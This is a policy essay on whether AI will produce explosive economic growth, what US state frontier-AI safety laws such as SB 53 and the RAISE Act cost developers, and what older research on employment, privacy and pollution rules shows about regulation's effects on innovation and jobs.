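The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas accept that AI's abilities are improving extremely fast, but they think economic growth above 10 percent is "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years and that 4 to 5 percent is a more reasonable expectation.

An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7 percent a year, and most people would consider that a transformation. Growth of 16.6 percent a year would make the economy ten times as large after 15 years and 100 times as large after 30. People who casually predict double-digit growth may not realise how large a change that implies.

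Moll and Imas agree that standard economic theory allows such growth, but they argue that it requires five things to happen together:

- Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI makes cheap.
- Somebody can afford to buy the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy much of the value.
- AI automates research, so that technology itself improves explosively.

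The second condition is another version of the weak-link argument. If AI makes software and legal advice almost free, people may spend their money on houses, restaurants and care instead. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Imas described a "relational sector" of goods and services that people value partly because a human is involved. Even if AI were excellent at such work, customers might still want a person. The fourth condition means that preventing accidents could help growth.

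Requiring five conditions makes an outcome look unlikely. If each had a 70 percent chance and they were independent, the chance of all five would be 17 percent. But the conditions are probably linked, because AI that could automate research would also be better at automating other work. The fifth condition may not be necessary. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, faster research raises the economy's stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent by 2030, and growth still exceeds 15 percent. However, the model assumes very capable AI, and Anthropic says that getting it would probably require AI that improves itself.

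Moll and Imas have bet that US economic growth per person will stay below 15 percent in every year up to 2033. They would probably lose the bet in the extreme scenario. But growth of 12 percent would refute their main claim even though they would still win the bet.

### The case for explosive growth

People who expect explosive growth reply that a weak link limits growth only until AI can do that task too. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) discusses work that Jones expects to resist automation for decades, such as rewiring an old building or running a kindergarten class. The essay predicts that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at whichever of these tasks the economy needs for growth. It cites measurements by the research organisation METR, which show a rapid increase in the length of tasks that AI can complete. That record is impressive, but it covers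 mostly computer work, and a robot that rewires a house also needs hands, safety approval and a factory to build it.

Growth could also accelerate long before AI can do every task. *AI and explosive growth redux*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes the group's simulation, in which growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI has automated 30 percent of tasks. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, people and firms also do 30 percent of tasks with AI, and growth is 15 percent, even though the model includes weak links. Weak links limit how far output can eventually rise, but they don't prevent a few years of very fast growth before output reaches that limit. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how quickly firms will adopt AI.

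Growth that fast is hard to sustain today because an economy can build more machines but not more workers, so each extra machine adds less. If AI and robots could do all the work, including making more AI and robots, the shortage of workers would no longer matter. If doubling the machines then exactly doubled output, growth could continue at a constant high rate, and if it more than doubled output, growth would keep accelerating. Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that if output falls even slightly short of doubling, growth eventually slows down again.

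The other source of acceleration is research. New ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Korinek and colleagues use an estimate that research effort must rise by about 2.9 percent for every 1 percent rise in the stock of ideas, or progress slows. Humans have managed this by training more scientists and spending more money. If AI does the research, better technology directly produces more and better researchers. Progress would still slow if each 1 percent improvement in technology raised research effort by only 2 percent, but it would accelerate if the increase were 4 percent.

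The Anthropic model can't produce such a loop, because it ties research budgets to GDP and doesn't let new ideas improve AI. Its authors therefore call their estimate of the research effect "likely a lower bound". A model by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Korinek does include the loop. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), it allows growth to explode despite bottlenecks, provided that automation spreads fast enough. Nobody knows whether the real economy meets such a condition, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists measuring it as work still to do.

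History gives the optimists some support. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate on explosive growth, one participant notes that growth is much faster now than before the industrial revolution, and that poorer countries have often grown by more than 10 percent a year while catching up. But those countries were mostly copying technology that existed elsewhere, which an economy at the frontier can't do.

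Explosive growth is possible in theory, but Moll and Imas have the better argument about the next decade. Double-digit growth by 2030 would require firms, customers and regulators to change their habits far faster than they have for any earlier technology. Growth of 4 or 5 percent would require much less change and still be at least twice the normal rate. Even if the benefits come slowly, AI could soon be dangerous because, as Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, an attacker needs to break only one weak link to do great damage.

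### The economists' letter and its critics

On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, 16 of them Nobel laureates, published a statement called *We Must Act Now*. Its organisers were Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Tom Cunningham and Korinek (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026). The chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed it (Lichtenberg, 2026). Within two days it had nearly 2,000 signatures.

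Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reprints the three-paragraph statement in full. The statement says that AI may become radically more powerful within 10 years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in much less time. It mentions both large-scale job losses and major gains in living standards, and calls for "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer AI "in a direction that complements humans and benefits society".

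Acemoglu signed even though he expects AI to have small effects on productivity. He thinks developers are trying to replace people when they should be building tools that help them. The Anthropic model gives his position some support. In its productivity formula, an AI tool that makes a worker twice as fast raises productivity as much as one that does the job alone at half the cost. But the model takes the mix of these two kinds of tool as given, so it can't show whether a government could change that mix.

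John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, responded to the statement on X with "You must be kidding" and objected to policymakers acting "before they have any idea what they're doing". He explained his reasons at length on a Cato Institute podcast.

Cochrane hopes AI will be as important as the steam engine. But he argues that technologies have always created new work for the people they displaced, and he sees no sign in current data that AI is different. He thinks governments can deal with any problems when they appear, and that attempts to steer a technology mostly protect existing businesses and workers from competition. He blames such attempts for stopping nuclear power for a generation and keeping genetically modified food out of Europe. He also objects to making developers get approval before they release a model, because governments would use the power to censor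 what chatbots say and large companies would use it to keep out competitors.

His most persuasive complaint is that the signatories never identify a market failure, meaning a reason why people acting in their own interest would produce a bad result. The economics writer Noah Smith raised a similar objection in *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)* (Smith, 2026), writing, "I'd like to know exactly what the actions are." The statement's vague wording made it easy for people with opposite views to sign, so its nearly 2,000 signatures are not evidence of support for any particular law.

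Cochrane's advice to wait is reasonable in the modest scenario and probably in the substantial one, where unemployment stays below 5 percent. In the extreme scenario, unemployment would rise from normal to higher than it was after the 2008 financial crisis in about two years. If a government started designing income support or retraining only after the layoffs began, the help would come too late for many of the people who needed it. Preparing these programmes in advance would cost little if the layoffs never came, and it wouldn't require anyone to steer the technology.

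Cochrane's demand that regulation be justified by a market failure is also a stronger argument against job protection than against safety rules. When a company replaces translators with software, the translators lose income but customers gain from lower prices, and economists don't normally consider that a market failure. They would recommend helping the translators directly and letting the software spread. The cost that OpenAI's models imposed on Hugging Face, by contrast, was an externality, which is the kind of market failure Cochrane asks for. A government can act on it without knowing whether AI will create or destroy jobs.

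## What do frontier safety rules cost the companies that must follow them?

Even when an externality justifies regulation, a particular rule may cost more than the harm it prevents. California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect a year later. Both are disclosure rules for frontier developers, so they show what the lightest kind of oversight costs.

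### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act require

Both laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ (a hundred trillion trillion) arithmetic operations. Any company that trains one must publish a short report when it releases the model and tell the state about serious safety incidents.

Heavier duties apply to "large" developers, whose revenue, including affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a safety framework that explains how they test for and reduce catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures 50 people or does $1 billion of damage. They must follow the framework, review it every year and summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a model. Every three months, they must send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from using their models internally.

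Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a law firm's guide, finds that the two states require identical frameworks and release reports. The main differences are these:

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Protection for whistleblowers | yes | no |
| Registration with the state | no | every two years, with a fee |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

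New York's law was originally much stricter. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, the version the legislature passed would have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul's amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum fines by 90%.

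The duties could grow again. New York's financial regulator can add reporting requirements without a new law, and Governor Hochul has suggested that the state might require a "kill switch" (Spangler 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

### How many companies the laws cover

Published accounts disagree on whether any model has crossed SB 53's compute threshold. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 3 crossed it, using 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations. xAI released that model in February 2025, seven months before California's governor signed the law. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* wrongly puts the threshold several orders of magnitude above current training runs, though it also says that the law covers five to eight companies. Even GPT-4, from 2023, used about a fifth of the threshold.

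*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts three models above the line as of May 2026: Grok 3, Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. It cites Epoch, but Epoch's list puts GPT-4.5 below the line, at 6.4 × 10²⁵, and puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which CSIS doesn't count, above it, at a "speculative" 1.5 × 10²⁶. Most developers don't publish these numbers, so Epoch often has to infer them from test scores. That method is off by a factor of about 2.2 on average, so either model could be on either side of the line.

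Epoch's list also stops in mid-2025. The computing power used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year, so a developer at half the threshold then would have crossed it within about five months if it kept pace. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecast about 10 models above the threshold by 2026 and 30 by the start of 2027. Anthropic published a framework for SB 53 before the law took effect.

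Five to eight companies is therefore a reasonable estimate for late 2026. xAI is clearly among them, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta very probably are. A better count should be available soon, because large developers must register with New York by 1 January and the state must publish a list of those that do. New York opened its registration portal in November.

### Paperwork, testing, delay and liability

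A safety rule can impose four kinds of cost on a developer: paperwork, testing, delay and expected liability. Paperwork includes writing safety frameworks, filing reports and paying lawyers to check them. Testing what a model can do takes researchers and computing time. Delay means losing sales because a model comes out later. Expected liability is the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size, so a 10 percent chance of a $1 million fine is an expected cost of $100,000.

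Official estimates of compliance costs mostly cover paperwork. American agencies have to estimate how many hours people will spend collecting and submitting information, but these estimates leave out sales lost to delays and may also leave out fees. New York, for example, will divide the cost of running its programme among the large developers. If the programme cost $6 million a year and six companies shared it equally, each would pay $1 million, which could be more than it spends on paperwork.

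Safety rules add testing costs only when they require tests a company would not have run anyway. Brookings notes that much of SB 53 requires what the major developers already say they do, and Anthropic endorsed the law partly for that reason. But CSIS cites a 2025 index in which only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangers such as bioterrorism. The other four might have to spend more, or they might promise little in their frameworks. The laws penalise companies for breaking their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise less.

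### Rinehart's estimates

*How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, collects the available cost figures. The most relevant figure is for a federal rule that was proposed under President Biden but never took effect. The rule would have required developers of advanced models and owners of very large computing clusters to report to the Commerce Department every quarter.

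The department expected the rule to take 5,000 hours a year in total, across at most 15 companies. With 15 companies, each would spend about 333 hours, or about eight weeks of one person's time. At $100.61 an hour, the wage for lawyers that Rinehart quotes from a California study, that would cost each company about $33,500 a year. With only five companies, each would spend 1,000 hours, at a cost of about $100,000.

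Industry groups told the department that 5,000 hours was far too low. The best-known alternative estimate is $570,000 to $815,500 per company per year, which Rinehart takes from a trade publication's interview with Peko Wan. Wan runs Pundi X, a company that helps shops accept cryptocurrency, so she had no special knowledge of frontier developers' costs. Still, her top figure isn't absurd, since it would pay for about 8,100 hours at the lawyers' wage, or four full-time staff.

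Rinehart also prompted three language models to play a compliance officer and estimate the hours needed in the first year. For the federal rule, ChatGPT's estimate was 280 hours, Grok's was 380 and Claude's was 1,140. Rinehart concludes that the models "consistently predicted much higher compliance costs" than officials did, but for this rule ChatGPT's estimate was lower than the official 333 and Grok's was only slightly higher. The models had no records of what companies actually spent, so their estimates are guesses, and Rinehart offers them only as a "gut check".

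His article also gives much larger figures, in the tens of billions of dollars, but these are for California privacy rules, not frontier AI rules. The privacy rules could apply to 52,326 businesses, which would have to assess the risks of handling personal data and let customers opt out of automated decisions. The state's economists estimated that the first year of risk assessments would take each business 120 hours, at a cost of $6,768. That is $354 million for all 52,326 businesses. At the same cost per business, the total for eight frontier developers would be about $54,000.

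The largest totals also seem to contain an arithmetic error. The state's central estimate for risk assessments is $207 million in the first year and at most $62 million in each later year. That adds up to at most $765 million over ten years, but Rinehart gives $4 billion to $7 billion. His totals for the rules on automated decisions are also about nine times what the state's figures imply.

For frontier developers, even Wan's highest figure is small. A company that only just counts as large has revenue of $500 million, and

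$815,500 / $500,000,000 = 0.0016, or about 0.16 percent.

An annual cost of $815,500 is 0.004 percent of revenue for a company with revenue of $20 billion. If eight companies each paid that amount, the total would be about $6.5 million a year, far too little to affect national growth. Leading the Future spent more than that total opposing Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act.

Wan's figure was for a different rule, and SB 53 and the RAISE Act require more than quarterly reports. But their paperwork would have to cost six times Wan's figure to reach even 1 percent of revenue for a company at the threshold.

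### What audits and delays would add

Illinois has gone further than California and New York. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026, and it takes effect in 2027. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes the law as modelled on those of the other two states. According to *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026), it also requires companies to hire independent auditors every year.

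An audit that took ten specialists 12 weeks at $395 an hour, the highest contractor rate in Rinehart's article, would cost about $1.9 million, more than twice Wan's top figure. The developer's own staff would also have to answer the auditors' questions.

Delaying a model's release can cost much more. Suppose a company with annual revenue of $500 million expects a new model to add 20 percent to its sales, or $100 million a year. Each week of delay would then cost about $1.9 million in sales, and four weeks would cost about $7.7 million. The table compares this with the other costs.

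| Cost | Amount for a company with $500 million in revenue | Share of revenue | Share if revenue is $20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal reporting rule, official hours | $33,500 | 0.007% | 0.0002% |
| Federal reporting rule, Wan's top figure | $815,500 | 0.16% | 0.004% |
| One outside audit (assumed) | $1.9 million | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| New York's maximum repeat fine | $3 million | 0.6% | 0.015% |
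| Four-week delay (assumed) | $7.7 million | 1.5% | 1.5% |

As a company grows, paperwork and audits become a trivial expense, but delays remain costly because the company has more sales to postpone. At $20 billion in revenue, the same four-week delay would cost about $308 million.

Lost sales overstate the loss of profit, because the company saves the computing power it would have used to serve those customers, and some of them will buy a month later. But the loss could be larger if customers sign long contracts with a rival in the meantime.

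Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act should cause much delay. The release report is due when the model comes out, and a company can use the technical summary (a "system card") that developers commonly publish anyway. A yearly audit need not hold up a release either. Delay becomes a serious cost when someone else must approve the model before release. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft bill that would require such approval. The cost to companies would depend on how long the government took to decide and how often it refused approval.

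### The EU's 17 percent

Opponents of AI regulation often say that the European Union's AI Act adds 17 percent to the cost of AI. The number comes from a 2021 study for the European Commission by the think tank CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone. They imagined an AI product that costs €170,000 to develop and estimated that meeting the Act's requirements for "high-risk" systems would cost €29,277, or 17 percent of that. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan.

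The estimate assumes that the company wasn't already doing any of the required work, such as keeping records and checking accuracy. It also applies only to high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to make up 5 to 15 percent of AI systems. If 10 percent are high-risk, the requirements add at most 1.7 percent to total spending on AI. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, used the study to predict a cost of €31 billion over five years, but the CEPS researchers objected that this misread their work.

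For some small companies, though, the 17 percent figure is too low because it leaves out the cost of the quality-management system that makers of high-risk products need. The study put the cost of setting one up at €193,000 or more, which is more than the hypothetical product costs.

The 17 percent figure does not apply to frontier models, because the study came out before ChatGPT and before legislators added the duties for general-purpose models. Those duties have applied since August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines in August 2026.

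The EU's heaviest duties start at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. In May 2026, CSIS counted about 15 models between the two thresholds. Developers of models above the EU threshold must evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also agree to outside evaluation, unless the model resembles one already considered safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator.

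A developer that already complies with SB 53 has done much of the work the EU requires. The extra work comes mainly from the EU's broader list of dangers, which includes large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights. Companies must also keep records for ten years, and the code sets reporting deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Even if all the European duties cost five times Wan's top figure, the total would be about $4 million, or 0.8 percent of $500 million in revenue.

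Potential fines are much larger in the EU than in America. The maximum for a general-purpose model is 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, that is $600 million, or 200 times New York's maximum.

### Do the rules protect large companies?

Sacks's charge of regulatory capture has a long history in economics. In 1971 George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation because it keeps out competitors. Fixed costs can also keep out competitors, even if no one intends it. Wan's figure of $815,500 is 0.16 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million, but 4 percent for a start-up with $20 million.

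The revenue threshold is meant to prevent this, and it mostly does. A start-up that trains a frontier model still has to publish a release report and report incidents, but it doesn't need a framework or have to pay the New York fee. Brookings mentions a worry that companies will stay just below a threshold to avoid the heavier duties. This seems unlikely for revenue, since few companies would turn away millions of dollars in sales to save $815,500 in paperwork. The computing power threshold could matter more to a developer that was already planning to train a model of about that size.

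Some large companies have also opposed these laws. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) records that Meta lobbied against SB 1047, the stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and opposed the RAISE Act through several industry groups. If such rules mainly hurt smaller rivals, Meta should have welcomed them. Anthropic did support SB 53, which fits Sacks's theory better but also fits the company's stated concern about safety.

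The evidence is better for a different kind of capture, in which companies weaken the rules that apply to them. CSIS found that versions of both New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 required outside evaluators. New York dropped the requirement after fierce opposition, and California added it in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. CSIS concludes that strict state bills have failed, while modest ones that mirror what the industry already does have become law. This influence makes the laws cheaper to follow but less likely to prevent harm.

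Approval rules are more open to regulatory capture than disclosure rules, as Cochrane warned, because a regulator that can block a model can also keep new companies out of the market. Under a disclosure rule, any company that files the reports can compete.

### Would one federal law be cheaper than many state laws?

Companies also complain that 50 states could write 50 different laws. So far, the extra cost of complying with a second state's law looks low. A developer can publish the same framework in California and New York, and can meet both incident deadlines by reporting within 72 hours. Tech:NYC (2025), one of the groups through which Meta had opposed New York's RAISE Act, called the law's alignment with California "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy".

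States could reduce the duplication further. New York may accept reports made under an equivalent federal rule in place of those required by its own law. Narayan (2026) suggests in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states could exchange confidential reports through a system that financial regulators already use.

The objection becomes stronger as the laws diverge. Of the three states, only Illinois requires audits, though Michigan is considering them too. New York's regulator can add duties that no other state imposes. A company can usually comply everywhere by following the strictest rule, but then one state in effect sets national policy. If two states ever made incompatible demands, no single policy would satisfy both.

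The usual remedy is federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws. In December 2025, Trump signed an order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funds. But *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), which compares American and Chinese rules, notes that overriding state laws generally takes an act of Congress.

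Preemption might not save companies money. In June 2026, House members of both parties proposed freezing state laws on AI development for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). The bill would also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). At the assumed price of $1.9 million each, two audits would cost $3.8 million a year, more than four times Wan's top figure. The Senate draft would also override state laws, but its power to block models could cost developers far more than several sets of similar paperwork. Some companies may still prefer a single national rule because it is predictable.

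### Will the rules spread to smaller developers?

A fixed threshold for computing power covers more models every year, because chips get cheaper and developers buy more of them. Epoch's central forecast is 235 notable models above 10²⁶ operations by 2030, with a range from 61 to 528 depending on investment. Some of the developers of these models could be fairly small by then.

The $500 million revenue test would still exempt those companies from the heavier duties unless legislators changed it, but the lighter duties would apply to them. They would also face some legal uncertainty. New York counts the computing power used in both the original training and later modifications, so a small company that adapts a large open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter, may need a lawyer to determine whether it has become a frontier developer. JD Supra's *California SB 53*, a compliance guide,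 advises companies to start by listing every model they have trained, fine-tuned or modified.

Legislators have so far moved away from regulating small developers. An early version of the RAISE Act covered a cheaper model distilled from a larger one (trained to imitate its outputs) if the developer spent at least $5 million on computing for it. The final law dropped this provision. Michigan's bill still has a $5 million test for individual models, but it applies only to developers that have spent more than $100 million on computing in a year.

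There is a safety argument for covering small developers too. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones it covered. If he is right, exempting small developers keeps costs down partly by leaving some of the danger unregulated. Both state laws let officials propose or make changes as the technology develops, and the EU can already designate a smaller model as a systemic risk. The full duties could cost a start-up with $20 million in revenue several percent of that revenue, so a law that covered such companies would need lighter paperwork or public money for the testing.

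## Have rules slowed innovation and jobs in other cases?

Frontier safety rules could do harm that compliance budgets don't show. A company might spend very little on paperwork and still cancel a project, delay a release or decide not to grow. The American laws are too new for anyone to have measured these effects well, so most of the evidence comes from older rules on employment, privacy and air pollution.

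### How a rule can slow innovation or encourage it

A rule can make a new product unprofitable. If a company expects a project to bring in $1 million and cost $900,000, a rule that adds $150,000 to the cost will stop it. A rule that delays the product can do the same, because a rival may reach customers first. And if a rule applies only to companies above a certain size, some will avoid growing past that size.

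But rules can also encourage innovation. A clear standard spares developers from guessing what a court or regulator will demand later, which makes long projects less risky. A limit on something companies used to do freely, such as polluting a river, gives their engineers a reason to look for better methods.

In 1991 Michael Porter, a Harvard Business School economist, argued that strict environmental rules need not weaken a company against its rivals and "often enhance" its position, according to *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* by Ambec, Cohen and colleagues. *Environmental policy, innovation and performance*, by Lanoie and Ambec, describes several versions into which economists have since split this claim. The weak version holds that environmental rules prompt companies to develop certain cleaner technologies. The strong version holds that well-designed rules can save companies more than they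 spend on complying. The "narrow" version holds that flexible rules encourage more innovation than rules that prescribe a technology.

Suppose a rule costs a paper mill $1 million a year, and its engineers respond with a cleaner process that saves $300,000 a year. The weak version holds for this mill because the rule prompted an innovation, but the mill is still $700,000 a year worse off. If the new process saved $1.2 million a year, the mill would be $200,000 a year better off, and the strong version would hold too.

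The obvious objection to the strong version is that a mill that could save $1.2 million would have done so without a rule. It might not have, either because it overlooked the opportunity or because it feared that rivals would copy the process before it recovered its research costs. Such cases surely exist, but they may not be typical. In 2013 Ambec and colleagues still found the evidence conflicting.

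AI may offer an example of the weak version. Bornstein and Bedi (2026) argue in *AI Cap-and-Trade* that American limits on chip exports pushed Chinese developers to get more out of each chip. DeepSeek, for instance, built models that use only part of their network at a time and compress what they hold in memory. But ordinary cost-cutting can also produce large savings. Google cut its emissions per prompt more than 30-fold without a legally imposed chip shortage. And DeepSeek would presumably still have preferred to have the chips. By analogy, a law requiring safety tests would probably lead to better and cheaper tests, but that doesn't mean it would make the models themselves more profitable.

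### French firms with 49 employees

French companies take on new duties when they reach 50 employees. They must, for example, create a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of payroll, set up a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, by Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, uses this threshold to study how regulation affects innovation, measured by patents.

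They found that the share of innovating firms drops sharply just below 50 employees. Firms of different sizes may differ in other ways too, so the researchers also looked at what happens when foreign demand for a firm's products rises. Firms normally respond by innovating more, but those just below the threshold responded much less.

Aghion and colleagues then used a model to estimate the effect on the whole economy. They found that the duties act like a 2.6 percent tax on profits and reduce innovation by 5.7 percent, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7 to 1.6 percent. After 50 years, the economy would be about 5 percent smaller than it would be without them.

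The harm was confined to incremental patents. An invented example shows why. Suppose a firm has 49 employees, and hiring two more would trigger duties that cost €40,000 a year. A small improvement that needs those two hires and adds €25,000 to annual profits before that cost isn't worth making, but a breakthrough that adds €400,000 is. If breakthroughs matter most for long-run growth, the estimate of the loss may be too high.

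Other research on employment law has found mixed effects on innovation. Aghion and colleagues cite one study which found that innovation rose in American states that made dismissal harder, possibly because employees work harder on new ideas when the company can't threaten to fire them and keep the gains. Another study, of multinational companies' subsidiaries across countries, found that strict employment protection reduced radical innovation but did not affect incremental innovation, the opposite of the French result.

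The French threshold affects many ordinary firms, for which a few extra duties matter, while the American frontier laws affect perhaps five to eight companies that stand to gain enormously from growing. Take a developer with $20 billion in revenue and, for illustration, a 20 percent profit margin. A 2.6 percent tax on its profits would cost $104 million a year, more than 100 times the highest published estimate of reporting costs ($815,500). A four-week delay, which would cost it about $308 million in sales, is much closer to the French burden. The French study is therefore a better warning about approval rules than about disclosure rules.

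### Europe's privacy law and the missing apps

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018. It gave people more control over their personal data and allowed fines of up to 4 percent of a company's revenue. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. It concluded that the law caused more than a third of available apps to disappear and that the rate of new launches fell by 47 percent.

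Developers can't predict which apps will succeed, so a rule that reduces launches by discouraging marginal projects also stops some future hits. According to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations*, the number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40 percent. Janßen and colleagues estimate that, in the long run, the benefit users get from apps would fall by about a third.

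Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had removed many of the apps itself. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to support newer versions of Android, and then began its first major purge of outdated apps. It was also getting better at detecting clones. The number of apps started to fall on 29 March 2018, when more than 116,000 disappeared in one day, and another half a million had gone by the end of April. By these figures, nearly half of that year's fall came before the GDPR took effect.

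This timing conflicts with the theory of Janßen and colleagues, which predicts that existing apps would leave when the law took effect and not earlier. Their survey of 650 German developers also suggests a smaller effect. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the law, and one in eleven had decided not to launch a finished app. But the survey missed developers who had gone out of business.

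The Oxford researchers point out that Apple's store had no similar drop. But Apple's store isn't a clean comparison, because the GDPR applied to its apps too and its $99 annual developer fee had probably already driven out many of the least valuable ones. A purge of old apps and clones also doesn't easily explain why fewer new apps became popular. The GDPR probably reduced innovation, but the claim that it destroyed a third of all apps is not convincing.

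App developers are a poor model for frontier developers. Many are tiny, so a data-protection officer or a lawyer is a large expense for them. The GDPR also restricted the targeted advertising that many of them relied on for income, whereas a safety report doesn't remove a developer's source of income. The app study would be more relevant if legislators extended frontier rules to start-ups, since nobody can predict which start-ups will become important.

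### Jobs lost at regulated plants and jobs lost overall

The best evidence on employment comes from American air-pollution law. After 1970 the Clean Air Act imposed much stricter rules on polluting factories in counties that failed federal air standards. *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity* (Greenstone, 2002) analysed 1.75 million factory records from 1967 to 1987. It compared polluting factories with clean ones in the same county and with factories in the same industry elsewhere, so that a local recession or a national slump in steel would not distort the result. It found that polluting industries in the strictly regulated counties lost about 590,000 jobs between 1972 and 1987 relative to polluting industries in other counties.

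The word "relative" is crucial. Suppose two counties each have 10,000 jobs in polluting industries, and a rule in one causes 1,000 jobs to move to the other. The regulated county now has 9,000 jobs and its neighbour 11,000. The gap is 2,000, but the country has lost no jobs. Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih (1998), in *Jobs versus the Environment*, raised this problem with an earlier version of Greenstone's work. They noted that one could just as well treat the strictly regulated counties as the normal case and conclude that the rules had created jobs elsewhere.

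Hafstead and Williams (2019), in *Jobs and Environmental Regulation*, also think that such comparisons overstate net losses. In their models, unemployed people take time to find work, and pollution taxes mostly move jobs from dirtier industries to cleaner ones. Much of the adjustment comes through hiring. An industry that replaces 40 percent of its workers every year can shrink by 20 percent in a year without layoffs if it halves its hiring. This doesn't help workers in a town whose only mine closes, and simplified models can miss such cases.

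Morgenstern and colleagues took a different approach and asked how many jobs environmental spending adds or removes within an industry. A plant's employment (*L*) equals labour's share of its costs (*v*) times its total costs (*TC*), divided by the wage (*P*):

*L* = *v* × *TC* / *P*.

A plant that spends $10 million a year, 30 percent of it on workers who earn $50,000 each, employs 60 people. A pollution rule can change this number in several ways:

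- The rule adds $500,000 to costs. If labour's share stays the same, the plant now employs 63 people to make the same output.
- Cleaning up takes more labour than ordinary production, so labour's share rises to 32 percent and employment to 67.
- The plant raises its prices and sells less. If output falls by 5 percent, it employs 64 people, still more than before. If output falls by 15 percent, it employs 57.

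Morgenstern and colleagues found an average net gain of 1.5 jobs for every $1 million of environmental spending across the paper, plastics, oil refining and steel industries. The margin of error runs from a loss of about 2.8 jobs to a gain of about 5.8, so the average effect could easily be zero, though the gains in plastics and oil refining were statistically significant. But the Census Bureau working paper *Environmental Regulation And Industry Employment* extended the method to more industries and years and found many implausibly large gains, which cast doubt on the original averages.

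Even where these job gains are real, they are not gains in productivity. A plant that needs 67 people to make what 60 used to make employs seven more people but is less productive. The same would be true of an AI developer that hired safety testers, unless the testing prevented losses or produced a better model.

A rule with a small net effect can also cause large losses for some workers. Walker (2013), in *The Transitional Costs of Sectoral Reallocation*, followed workers from job to job after Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990. Those in newly regulated plants lost a total of more than $5.4 billion in earnings, mostly because they spent time out of work or earned less in their next job. IZA's *Award-winning paper on the costs of environmental policy* (2016) puts the average loss per worker at 20 percent of earnings before the rule. These losses were small compared with the law's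 health benefits, but those benefits went mostly to other people.

A few AI developers employ far fewer people than American heavy industry did, so rules on them could hardly cause direct job losses on the scale Greenstone measured. The developers' staff also have skills other employers want. The pollution studies are more relevant to electricians who might lose data-centre work under a pacing law.

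### Abiri's argument against deregulating for advantage

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that countries gain little by dropping safety rules to win the AI race, a policy he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". He thinks it makes sense only if a country can keep the lead it gains, rules slow developers substantially, and getting ahead without safeguards makes the country safer. He disputes all three assumptions, though only the first two are mainly economic.

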